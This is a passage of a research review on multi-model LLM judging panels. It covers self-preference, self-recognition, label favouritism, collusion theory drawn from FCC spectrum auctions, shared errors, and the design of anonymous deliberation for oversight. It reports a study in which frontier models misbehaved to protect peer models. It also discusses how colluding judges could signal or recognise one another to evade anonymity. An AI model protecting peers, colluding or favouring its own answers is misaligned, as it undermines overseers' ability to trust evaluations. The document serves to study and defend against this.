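Seven of the ten judges in the story task scored their own selections higher than others' even without labels. That alone doesn't show bias, because a good author's work deserves a high score. Kimi K2.6 showed the strongest preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best.

Chae and colleagues therefore estimated how many points a judge adds when rating its own work, after adjusting for the judge's harshness and the quality of each author's selections. The estimate was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On every quality, those two judges gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time.

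A judge that gives everything the same score can look biased in this analysis. Suppose the other judges rate Llama's selections a point below the other models', while Llama rates every model's selections 5.5. Llama hasn't favoured its own selections, but the analysis counts its failure to score them a point lower as self-preference.

Excluding judges after seeing their scores is risky, but the researchers also found no significant average self-preference in blind judging when they kept all ten judges and let its strength differ from judge to judge. The strength varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, so some judges probably still favoured their own work and others marked it down.

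Most studies use text, where a different error can arise. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. A judge that got the question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, and if it guesses, it will pick its own about half the time. Earlier researchers treated a vote for the judge's own answer in such cases as harmful self-preference.

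As a control, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model, and kept the same rival:

Excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

A judge that only guesses has an excess of zero. The table shows selected results. QuALITY tests the reading of long passages, and AlpacaEval contains open-ended requests.

| Judge | Test | Picks its own worse answer | Excess, in points |
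| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY | 35.3% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues report that uncertainty explains 89.6% of the self-preference found with earlier methods. That average counts reversals, such as the one for Llama 3.1 8B, as reductions of more than 100%. In the 28 results where a significant preference remained, the control removed about three quarters of the original preference. Self-preference is therefore much smaller than earlier estimates, but the larger models in the table still show a lot of it on MMLU.

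The remaining preference could arise without the judge recognising its own work. A judge may favour its own wrong answer over a different wrong answer simply because it rates its own as correct. Roytburg and colleagues partly ruled this out by using only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, which gave similar but noisier results.

The control also helps explain a disagreement about model size. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a judge chose its own answer with how often three strong outside models chose that answer. It found that small models were the most biased. Against a much larger rival, Qwen 2.5 0.5B chose its own answers 41.7 points more often than the outside models did. But a tiny model that guesses will choose its own answer about half the time, even if that answer is better far less often. In the table above, the same model picked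 its own answer 49.8% of the time when that answer was worse and had almost no excess, so the bias the paper measured was probably guessing.

### Can a judge recognize its own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed self-recognition as a cause of self-preference in 2024, after finding that models better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the mixed early evidence. Some models identified their own text more often than chance, but Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability to do so. When they asked models which answer was their own, the models picked the one that seemed best. If judges generally do this, measured self-recognition will correlate with self-preference even when no judge recognizes its own work.

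Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a different explanation, that judges like text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the judge gave each token before reading it. If p is 50% for every token, the perplexity is 2, and if p is 25%, it is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge that scores predictable text higher would look as if it favoured its own work.

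Chae and colleagues argue that their blind test counts against this explanation, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. This argument is fairly weak, because the sentences came from a shared pool and appeared in random order. A judge's own selection may therefore not have been much easier to predict, word by word, than another model's.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked at models' next-token predictions for signs that they recognise their own text. Five open-weight models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 prompts, then each read all five sets of answers. The researchers measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. The difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 natural-log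 units for those with about 70 billion. A drop from 1.0 to 0.7 units is equivalent to going from 2.7 equally likely next tokens to 2.0.

This effect came from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Without that training, Llama 3.1 70B's predictions had about the same entropy on its assistant version's answers as on other models' answers. The effect also appeared when the text was outside the assistant's part of the conversation, so removing the markers that label that part would not remove it.

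Lower entropy doesn't show that a model can report which text it wrote. G. and Lindsey tested that separately by writing the start of Llama's answer and then asking it whether someone had done so. For example, they asked it to think of a food and began its reply with "Haggis is". Across five topics, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone had written the opening for it. When the researchers replaced its stored representation of the request with one for a request to describe haggis, it no longer detected the inserted opening. Its answer depended on comparing the text with that stored representation, and the internal signals that track surprise and entropy played no part.

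A judge could therefore favour its own text without being able to identify it, or the reverse. But neither test involved judging, and the models tested were all much weaker than the strongest of 2026. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 open-weight models represent their own messages in a conversation differently from other text. This makes self-recognition plausible in many models, but not all.

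### Changing the words

If judges recognize their own answers by style, rewording those answers should reduce self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of about 4,200 words. Each model gave an answer and a reason. A judge then compared its own response with a rival's twice, with the order swapped the second time. The researchers kept only consistent verdicts on pairs with exactly one right answer. They use the term "harmful self-preference" for cases where the judge chose its own wrong answer.

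In a separate prompt, each judge had to identify which response it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, claiming to have written a response and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63. This is consistent with self-recognition, but also with judges claiming whichever answer they agree with, as in the tests by Davidson and colleagues.

A stronger test is to change the text. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's response with synonyms. Harmful self-preference fell for all five of their main judges. They also published exact figures for four further judges:

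| Judge | Picks its own wrong answer | After the swap | Identifies its own answers | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Replacing two words with synonyms lowered harmful self-preference by 3 to 7 points, a lot for such a small edit, but most of it remained. Much of what remained may come from judges finding the questions hard, since Roytburg and colleagues found on the same test that two small judges chose their own wrong answers less often than another model's.

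Mistral Small's results are hard to explain by self-recognition, because it could hardly ever identify its own answers yet had the strongest harmful self-preference in the table and the largest drop. Either it responded to familiar wording without recognizing it, which would be consistent with the entropy results, or the swap made its answers slightly less convincing. When Mahbub and Feng checked for the second possibility, thirty human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 pairs, and judges reacted much less to the swap when neither answer was their own.

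Rewording can also make a judge reject its own right answers. Overall accuracy, which counts those cases, rose for six of the nine judges, including by 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, even though that judge had one of the clearest biases towards itself. DeepSeek-V3 estimated that it beat other models 73% of the time, when the true figure was 66%.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its rival's response, so that both responses would sound like the judge. Harmful self-preference went up, and judges identified their own answers more often. Their explanation is that when style no longer separates the responses, the judge chooses the one it agrees with and assumes that response is its own. Removing this preference would mean stopping a judge from using its own beliefs about what is right, which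 is most of what makes it useful.

Chen and colleagues had more success when DeepSeek-V3, which was not one of the judges under test, rewrote both responses to open-ended requests in a shared style. The gap between the judge's verdicts and the outside models' fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B, both without assistant training. Open-ended requests have no answer letter for the judge to agree with, which may be why style accounted for more of the bias. Some of the drop could also have occurred because rewriting made good and bad responses more alike in quality, though the researchers report that it barely changed the content.

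Mahbub and Feng had another model rewrite the judges' own wrong coding solutions in a different programming style, and confirmed that the rewritten code still gave the same output. Judges then picked the right solution over their own wrong one at least as often as before, against each of six rival models. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own code with GPT-4o's, the rate rose from 39% to 50%. But some of these comparisons used only a handful of programs.

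### Judges that confer

Using several judges should reduce the influence of any one judge's taste, unless the judges sway one another. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of combining judges, and both hid which model wrote each answer. In the debate version, one model scores two answers, a critic challenges the scores, and the first model may revise them. In the other, several judges score the answers separately, and a meta-judge reads their verdicts and decides.

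The researchers tested for bias by making a change that shouldn't affect the verdict and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. The table averages the published figures for nine judge-critic pairs on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

| Change | Same verdict, judge alone | Same verdict, after one exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the order of the answers | 79% | 70% |
| Make one answer longer | 73% | 65% |
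| Say that most people prefer one answer | 75% | 71% |
| Ask the judge to reason first | 82% | 71% |

Verdicts became less stable after one exchange, and further rounds did not restore their stability. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But verdicts can also change because the procedure is noisy, and this procedure encourages the critic to disagree. Noise would explain why all four figures fell together. To measure it, the comparison needs a control that runs the same debate twice without changing anything. And if a judge changes its verdict after reasoning first, the new verdict may be better.

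The bandwagon test, which adds a sentence about what most people prefer, produced the smallest drop. It measures how judges respond to a reported majority outside the panel rather than to fellow judges' real votes, so it is weak evidence on whether judges follow one another when they see each other's scores.

Overall, meta-judges, which read other judges' verdicts before deciding, stayed within about two points of a single judge's stability. They did best when the order of the answers was swapped. On a second set of questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders 79% of the time alone and 85% of the time after reading four judges' verdicts. Meta-judges did less well when the judges were told which answer most people prefer. On that test, DeepSeek-V3's stability fell from 69% alone to 64% when it had to pick one of four verdicts. All four judges had read the same sentence about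 the majority's preference, so their verdicts could all lean the same way.

Ma and colleagues adapted a Qwen model so that the order of answers could not affect it, and found that it helped more as a critic in a debate than as a member of a meta-judge's pool. After three rounds of debate with this critic, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts stayed the same when the answers were reordered, compared with 65% when the critic was another copy of GPT-4o-mini. Adding the Qwen model to the pool made little difference, because the meta-judge did not favour its verdicts over the others.

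### What a varied panel averages out

Separate scores from different models can work well. In *Language Model Council* (2025), Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had 20 models rank one another's responses to conflicts between people. The council's ranking matched human evaluations better than any single judge's did.

Averaging scores across judges dilutes self-preference. In a panel of ten judges, only one score for each answer comes from its author. If that judge adds 0.43 points to its own answer's score, the size of the label effect in the story task, the average rises by 0.04. In a panel of three, it rises by 0.14. If every contestant is also a judge and all add the same amount to their own scores, the ranking doesn't change. A contestant that isn't a judge would be at a disadvantage.

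Averaging judges' votes doesn't remove a bias they all share. In the blog-post test, the three judges gave Gemini's posts an average of about 21% of their votes without names and about 4% with true names. Adding more judges with the same opinion of Gemini would not have reduced this bias, but hiding the names would. Hiding names doesn't correct errors that judges share with the models they judge, however.

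Mahbub and Feng recommend that no model judge its own answers. The program that assigns the judging can enforce this without showing any judge a name, but it then has to correct for how harsh each judge is. In the blind story task, Claude Opus 4.7 gave other models' selections an average of 3.50, while Mistral Large 3 gave them 6.02. Suppose the two models submit equally good work and all ten judges score at their usual level. If neither model judges itself, Claude's entry averages 4.69 because the harshest judge doesn't score it, while Mistral's averages 4.41 because the most generous judge doesn't score it. That gap of 0.28 points is much larger than the 0.04 that self-preference would have added. Subtracting each judge's usual score before averaging removes the gap.

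## Does hiding identity make collusion harder?

Hiding identity should disrupt some collusion and most label favouritism, but it can't affect mistakes that agents share. Any of these could explain why two agents on a panel keep giving each other's answers top marks, even when the answers are wrong. Colluding agents coordinate to serve an aim of their own against the purpose of the procedure. Agents that carry the same label may favour it without any such aim. Agents that learned the same mistakes in training may each sincerely think the other is right.

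### Telling the three apart

Reid and colleagues separate some of these causes in their list of ways a company's own agents can fail. They distinguish "monoculture collapse", where agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses, from mixed motives, where agents pursue separate goals and the group does worse. Both can produce the same suspicious pattern of marks, so to tell them apart an overseer has to change something and see whether the pattern changes. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

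| Change | Collusion | Favouring a label | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the labels | Favours go to the wrong agents until partners find each other again | Favours follow the new labels | No effect |
| Have each agent grade alone, with authors hidden | Favours mostly stop | Favours stop | No effect |
| Tell agents that they will never meet again | Favours become rarer | Little effect | No effect |

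The second test is probably the most useful. If a judge still gives a wrong answer top marks without knowing who wrote it, the judge has most likely mistaken it for a correct one. Del Giudice and colleagues used the first test to tell that their factions came from labels and not from similar training.

Retaliation is further evidence of collusion, because an agent that merely likes a label has no reason to punish a partner for giving an honest mark. But none of these tests is conclusive. Colluders might recognize each other's writing without labels, or they might share a goal and cooperate even if they don't expect to meet again.

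### Why colluders need to recognize each other

Economists explain lasting collusion with a repeated game. Suppose two judges each gain 3 points a round by inflating each other's marks. If one judge accepts a high mark but gives a low one, it gains 5 points that round. Its partner then stops cooperating, and both get 1 point in every later round.

Let δ be the weight a judge gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if the judge is impatient or if the game may end. The two plans are worth:

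Keep colluding: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

Break ranks: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that colluding is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. A judge that weights the next round at least half as much as this one will keep colluding.

This assumes that the partner always knows whom to punish. Suppose instead that it identifies and punishes the cheat with probability q, and otherwise carries on as before. The condition becomes:

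δ ≥ 1 / (1 + q)

If the cheat is always caught (q = 1), the threshold is again 0.5. It rises to 0.67 if the cheat is caught half the time and to 0.8 if caught a quarter of the time. If nobody can ever identify the cheat, no weight below 1 is enough to sustain collusion. Bajari and Yeo (2008) likewise argue in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* that many models of collusion depend on retaliation, which is harder when participants can't see who did what.

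Anonymity weakens the threat of punishment but doesn't always remove it. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that strangers who can't recognize one another may still cooperate if everyone who has been cheated stops cooperating with everybody. The breakdown then spreads until it reaches the original cheat. This punishment is clumsy because it hurts innocent partners and may be slow.

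The theory also suggests that anonymity matters little when two agents debate one question for two rounds and remember nothing afterwards. Neither can punish the other after the last round, so neither should collude in that round. Knowing this, they have no reason to collude in the first round either. Anonymity matters more on a panel whose members judge hundreds of questions and remember earlier ones.

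Anonymity also does little against agents that want the same outcome. Two copies of a model with the same hidden goal would gain nothing by betraying each other, so they would cooperate without the threat of punishment. They may not need to communicate if each can work out what the other will do.

### Threats in the last three digits

One real case is the radio licence auctions run by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sold licences for hundreds of local markets at once. Companies could bid on any licence in each round, and the auction ended only when nobody raised a bid on any of them. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name.

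Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Two companies, USWest and McLeod, were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been leading with $287,000. USWest used the last three digits to show McLeod that the bid was a response to the contest over Rochester. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back, and then bid on Rochester again. USWest responded by bidding $62,378 on another McLeod market, and won Rochester.

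Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids for similar threats and found 37 bouts of retaliation. In 19 of them, the company that retaliated placed the winning bid on the licence it wanted within five rounds. Threats with a market number in the digits worked 12 times out of 23, and threats without one worked 7 times out of 14. The numbers are small, but the similar success rates suggest that the code was convenient but not necessary. A company could threaten a rival by outbidding it in a market the rival cared about, as long as both knew who was bidding.

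Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. For two of the three groups of licences, they paid $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for the other bidders. They still paid less after the researchers adjusted for differences between markets.

However, prices were not noticeably lower on the licences that companies won after a threat. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that companies made threats where competition was fiercest, and that the possibility of a threat kept prices down elsewhere. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and they stress that all their evidence of intent is circumstantial.

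### The regulator hides the names

The FCC first removed the code by making companies choose their bids from a short menu. For a large auction in 2006, it also proposed hiding who made each bid. Its notice in the Federal Register (2006) records the objection that small companies wanted to know what large ones were bidding, partly because their investors took a market leader's bid as a sign that a licence was worth the money. The track-record argument for showing models' names is similar, since a name helps others judge how much weight to give an answer.

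As a compromise, the FCC would hide bidders' names only if competition looked weak. It divided the total bidding eligibility that companies had paid for by the amount needed to cover every licence, and would hide the names if the ratio was below 3. According to Bajari and Yeo, the ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed visible.

In that auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for a licence in Hawaii. T-Mobile immediately made its only bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had been leading for 55 rounds. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid on Hawaii again. The menu of bid amounts prevented bidders from coding messages in the digits of their bids, but T-Mobile could still see which rival to punish.

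The FCC hid bidders' identities in its next big auction, regardless of how strong the competition looked (*Auction of 700 MHz Band Licenses Scheduled for January 24, 2008*, 2007). Bajari and Yeo compared the two auctions using several definitions of retaliation. Bouts of retaliation fell from 38 with names to 17 without under the strictest definition, but only from 317 to 275 under the loosest. The anonymous auction also had more than twice as many bids, so the rate per bid fell by about 80% under the strictest definition.

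The comparison is suggestive at best, as Bajari and Yeo acknowledge. The licences and bidders were different, and the FCC also reduced the number of possible bids from nine to at most three. The anonymous auction still had 275 bouts, but bidders there were not supposed to know who had outbid them, so much of the apparent retaliation must be coincidence. The same method probably counted many coincidences in 2006 too.

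Hiding names should work less well on language models than on companies. A bid chosen from a short list of prices reveals almost nothing beyond the price, but a paragraph of argument can also identify its author. Even bids can do this if companies choose the digits. In the 1996 auction, a company called NorthCoast ended many of its bids in "011", which would have identified it even if names had been hidden. Agents could do the same with a phrase, or recognize each other's style. To prevent deliberate collusion, a designer would have to restrict what agents can write, for example to the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and that would remove the reasoning that makes deliberation useful.

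### Trust that follows a label

Experiments on models provide more evidence about favouritism than about deliberate collusion. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, put 20 agents in a simulated society for 500 turns. Half belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon, both meaningless names. On each turn, one agent met another at random and chose to compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticize.

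Each agent had a trust score for every other agent, starting at 0.5. After each action, fixed rules changed the scores, adding 0.15 for a compliment and subtracting 0.15 for criticism. Agents saw their own scores when choosing what to do. Lee measured bias as an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group.

When the prompt hid other agents' groups, the average bias was within 0.008 of zero for all six models. When it showed them, the bias ranged from 0.014 for OLMo 2 7B to 0.100 for Qwen3 8B. Llama 3.1 8B was about 12 percentage points more likely to compliment a member of its own group. Showing the group labels only twice per turn, instead of up to 21 times, still produced 34% to 80% of the bias.

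The size of the final gap depends on Lee's rules, because a compliment raised trust on both sides and the scores then fed back into the prompts. The models chose whom to compliment, so those choices are better evidence than the size of the gap. For Falcon 3 10B, trust within groups was 0.67, the same as when labels were hidden, while trust between groups fell to 0.62.

The agents had nothing to gain from this behaviour, and it disappeared when the labels were removed, though it could look like collusion because two camps trade favours and their members increasingly trust one another. In another condition, Lee limited each agent to two cooperative acts or alliance offers in every ten of its turns. Colluders might have saved these for their partners, but the bias did not rise for any model, and for Qwen3 it fell to 0.062. This is only weak evidence against collusion, because the limit also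 left agents with fewer ways to build trust.

An overseer could easily miss the favouritism. Agents did not criticize or gossip more when labels were visible, so counting hostile actions would not have revealed it. Lee found it by checking who received each action.

Anonymous agents may still have formed alliances in the hidden-label runs, because they could tell individuals apart and see how much they trusted each one. Two agents from different groups could have repeatedly done each other favours, and a measure that compares group averages would not detect it.

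Removing group names may leave other signs of similarity. *Truth or Tribe* (2026), a study of favouritism among agents with personas, defines in-group and out-group peers by how similar their personas are to the agent's own, rather than by arbitrary group names. A designer who hides model names but displays each agent's role may therefore still give agents a basis for favouring some peers over others.

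### Loyalty without a bargain

An agent may also protect a peer without expecting anything in return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it evaluated, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, misbehaved to protect another model. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers leave the motive open, suggesting either a general reluctance to harm other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity".

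Neither motive fits the repeated game. An agent that dislikes harming its peers isn't tempted to betray them and doesn't need fear of punishment to stop it. It also may not care which model it is protecting. If so, replacing "Claude" with "Agent 2" would change little, because the agent still knows that Agent 2 is a model. The designer would have to hide how the judgement affects Agent 2.

An experiment could test whether this makes judges more lenient in an ordinary deliberation. A judge would mark the same flawed answer twice, once with no stated consequences and once after reading that a low mark would lead to the author's replacement. Repeating this with a named and an unnamed author would show whether anonymity reduces any leniency.

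### Mistakes that models share

Judges can also be lenient simply because they make the same mistakes as the model they are judging. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how often they agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

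Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 0.3%, so chance agreement is 81.3%. Now suppose they give the same wrong answer on 6% of questions. Both are then right on 86%, so they agree on 92%, and their similarity is (0.92 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.57. The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so it also captures near misses.

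Nine judges then marked answers from a range of models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A preference for familiar style could explain part of this, but a judge that would make the same error as the answering model will accept that error in any style.

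Shared errors are common. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had guessed randomly among nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly across questions, from about 23% to 100%.

Model names don't reliably show which models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two related Llama models and 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, even though Google and Writer have announced no connection between their models. A reader who saw those two names would probably treat the models' answers as independent evidence.

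Both 2025 studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. This is worrying for panels of strong models, but errors in the tests' answer keys may explain part of the trend. Strong models are marked wrong on few questions, and in some of those cases the key is wrong. If every strong model gives the true answer to such a question, the comparison counts it as a shared error. Checking and correcting the keys for questions that the strongest models are all marked wrong on would show how much of the trend remains.

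### Why anonymity can't remove shared errors

Agents give their first answers before reading anything from their peers, so hiding names cannot prevent errors shared in those answers. It may change how much weight agents give one another afterwards, but if they all start with the same wrong answer, any weighting leads to that answer.

Shared errors make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose five agents share a false belief that makes them all wrong on 10% of questions, and each is independently right on 90% of the rest. Each agent is then right on 81% of questions overall, and their majority is right on about 89%. The majority of five independent agents with the same 81% accuracy would be right on about 95%. Adding more agents with the same false belief cannot raise the first panel's accuracy above 90%, whether or not names are hidden.

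In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were independent and each was right only 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but with 15 models, some of those answers were probably lucky.

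Keeping agents independent by hiding names or the running tally preserves whatever differences the models already have, but can't create new ones. To get more, the designer has to choose models that fail on different questions, and measuring this requires knowing which model gave each answer.

### One operator with several voices

Anonymity also lets a dishonest participant pass off one opinion as several. If agents know one another only by number, one operator can enter three that all repeat the same model's answer. Suppose that model is right 70% of the time on questions with two options. The odds that its answer is right are 7 to 3, but a reader who takes the agents for independent voters will cube those odds and become about 93% confident instead of 70%.

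This is a small risk when one company runs the panel, since its program chooses which models to call. It matters when outsiders can contribute agents, or when several products with different names run on the same model. Averaging members' views may dilute one saboteur's influence, but it gives little protection if the saboteur controls most of the seats.

Knowing who controls each participant helps against collusion. Showing names isn't enough, because an operator can invent names as easily as numbers. Every bidder's name was visible in an FCC auction that began in 2000, yet a lawsuit accused AT&T of using another company as a front to bid on licences reserved for small businesses. The FCC published who controlled each bidder and who owned more than 10% of it, even when it planned to hide who made each bid. It also warned bidders against using the same person to place their bids, since that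 person could pass information between them. The equivalent for a panel is a verified record of who runs each agent and on which model. The aggregator can use this record without showing it to the agents.

Anonymity can also hide which agents have been unreliable. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models can identify the most reliable of four peers from a history of earlier interactions. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On questions from MMLU-Pro, most models succeeded more than 90% of the time. On the harder GPQA, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more than 85% of the time, and two small Qwen models succeeded 40% to 52.5% of the time. If every message came from an unnumbered "agent", the models would have no history of each peer to learn from.

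A pseudonym that lasts from question to question would restore that history without revealing any model's name. But it would also let colluders recognize and punish each other, which the FCC wanted to prevent. Both abilities depend on linking a model's messages across questions, so a designer can't give agents one without the other. Changing the pseudonyms after every question removes both, but the aggregator can still keep each model's record and give less weight to the unreliable ones.

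## Who should see what in a deliberation built for oversight?

Committees and expert panels had to decide who sees which names long before multi-model deliberation existed. The Delphi method and double-blind peer review both hide names from the people judging an opinion, while an organizer keeps the full record.

### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method began as a way to make long-term forecasts. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, describe the usual steps:

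1. Each expert answers the question privately.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median, sometimes with reasons or confidence.
3. The experts answer again, without learning who said what.
4. The rounds continue until answers stop changing much. The facilitator then combines the final answers, usually with equal weights.

*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists anonymity as one of Delphi's four components, along with repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical average. Some facilitators instead weight experts by their measured performance, which requires a record of who gave each answer.

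Rowe and Wright reviewed trials of the method in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi did better than combining separate judgements in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Only the second comparison is relevant to anonymity, because people who judge separately never see each other's views, with or without names. But Delphi differs from ordinary discussion in several ways, so anonymity may explain only part of its advantage.

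Delphi also leaves the majority visible. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that panellists still feel pressure towards consensus, and that a confident panellist may be signalling status rather than expertise. In a multiple-choice experiment reported in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, seeing just a summary of the group's answers influenced people substantially. In a forecasting task run by Bolger and colleagues, group size affected how often people changed their minds but not how much they improved. A panel of models that copies Delphi should probably pass on the reasons and withhold the summary of votes.

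### Blind reviewers, informed editors

In double-blind peer review, reviewers don't know who wrote a paper and authors don't know who reviewed it, but the editor knows both. *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compares reviews made with and without authors' names at a computer science conference with 500 submissions. Each paper had four reviewers, two of whom saw the names. For papers that blind reviewers rated equally, seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 if an author was famous and by 2.10 if an author worked at a top company.

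For *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's. The paper was the same, so the differences came from the names, which shows how heavily people rely on reputation even with the full text in front of them. Reputation can still be useful, as a laureate's papers may be better on average.

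Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2018) found that 74% to 90% of reviews at three software conferences contained no correct guess about who wrote the paper. Guessing is easier for models on a panel because they choose among a handful of possible authors rather than thousands.

### When anonymity strengthens conformity

Hiding who people are can also make them conform more. In *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001) had 75 students discuss by computer how a hospital should cope with too many patients. Beforehand, the students unscrambled sentences that stressed either efficiency or care for others. Some groups saw photographs of their members during the discussion and others did not.

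Raters then scored the students' solutions from 1 to 5, giving higher scores to those that emphasized efficiency more. Anonymous groups averaged 3.70 after the efficiency sentences and 2.51 after the caring ones. Groups with photographs averaged 2.98 and 3.75, a difference in the opposite direction that was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, only two of the four members in each group had read efficiency sentences. The other two used more and more efficiency words as the discussion went on, but only in anonymous groups. Postmes and colleagues argue that people who can't see one another as individuals think of themselves more as group members and adopt the group's norms. The students wrote their solutions in private, so they probably weren't trying to please an audience. But the experiments had only 21 and 16 groups, and other studies that influenced people through word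 puzzles have often failed to replicate.

The "anonymous" students also had usernames that combined a group letter, A or B, with a number, and a warm-up task had made the two groups compete. So the experiment compared a shared tag alone with a shared tag plus a face. For models, this is a reason not to remove individual names while leaving a shared tag. It is a weaker reason to avoid plain pseudonyms, since the agents that Del Giudice and colleagues gave only names like "agent_3" did not split into factions.

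### Karpathy's LLM Council

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a small program called LLM Council in late 2025, and several software projects have since copied its design. Four models answer the user's question separately. The program labels their answers Response A to Response D and prompts each model to assess and rank them. A "chairman" model then reads the answers and rankings and writes the final answer. By default, the council consists of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, and Gemini 3 Pro is also the chairman.

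Andrej Karpathy's code sends all the answers to every model, so each model also ranks its own, although VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy* describes each model as reviewing its counterparts' answers. The prompt doesn't mark which answer is the model's own, but the program includes these self-rankings in the averages.

The code doesn't shuffle the answers either. Response A comes from the first model on the designer's list, unless that model failed to answer. If judges tend to prefer answers that come early, the same model benefits every time.

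The answers are anonymous during ranking, but the chairman, which writes the final answer for the user, sees the models' names above their answers and rankings. Gemini 3 Pro, as chairman, therefore reads its own answer under its own name before writing the final one. The rankings refer to answers by letter, and the prompt doesn't list which model each letter stands for, so the chairman has to infer this from the order.

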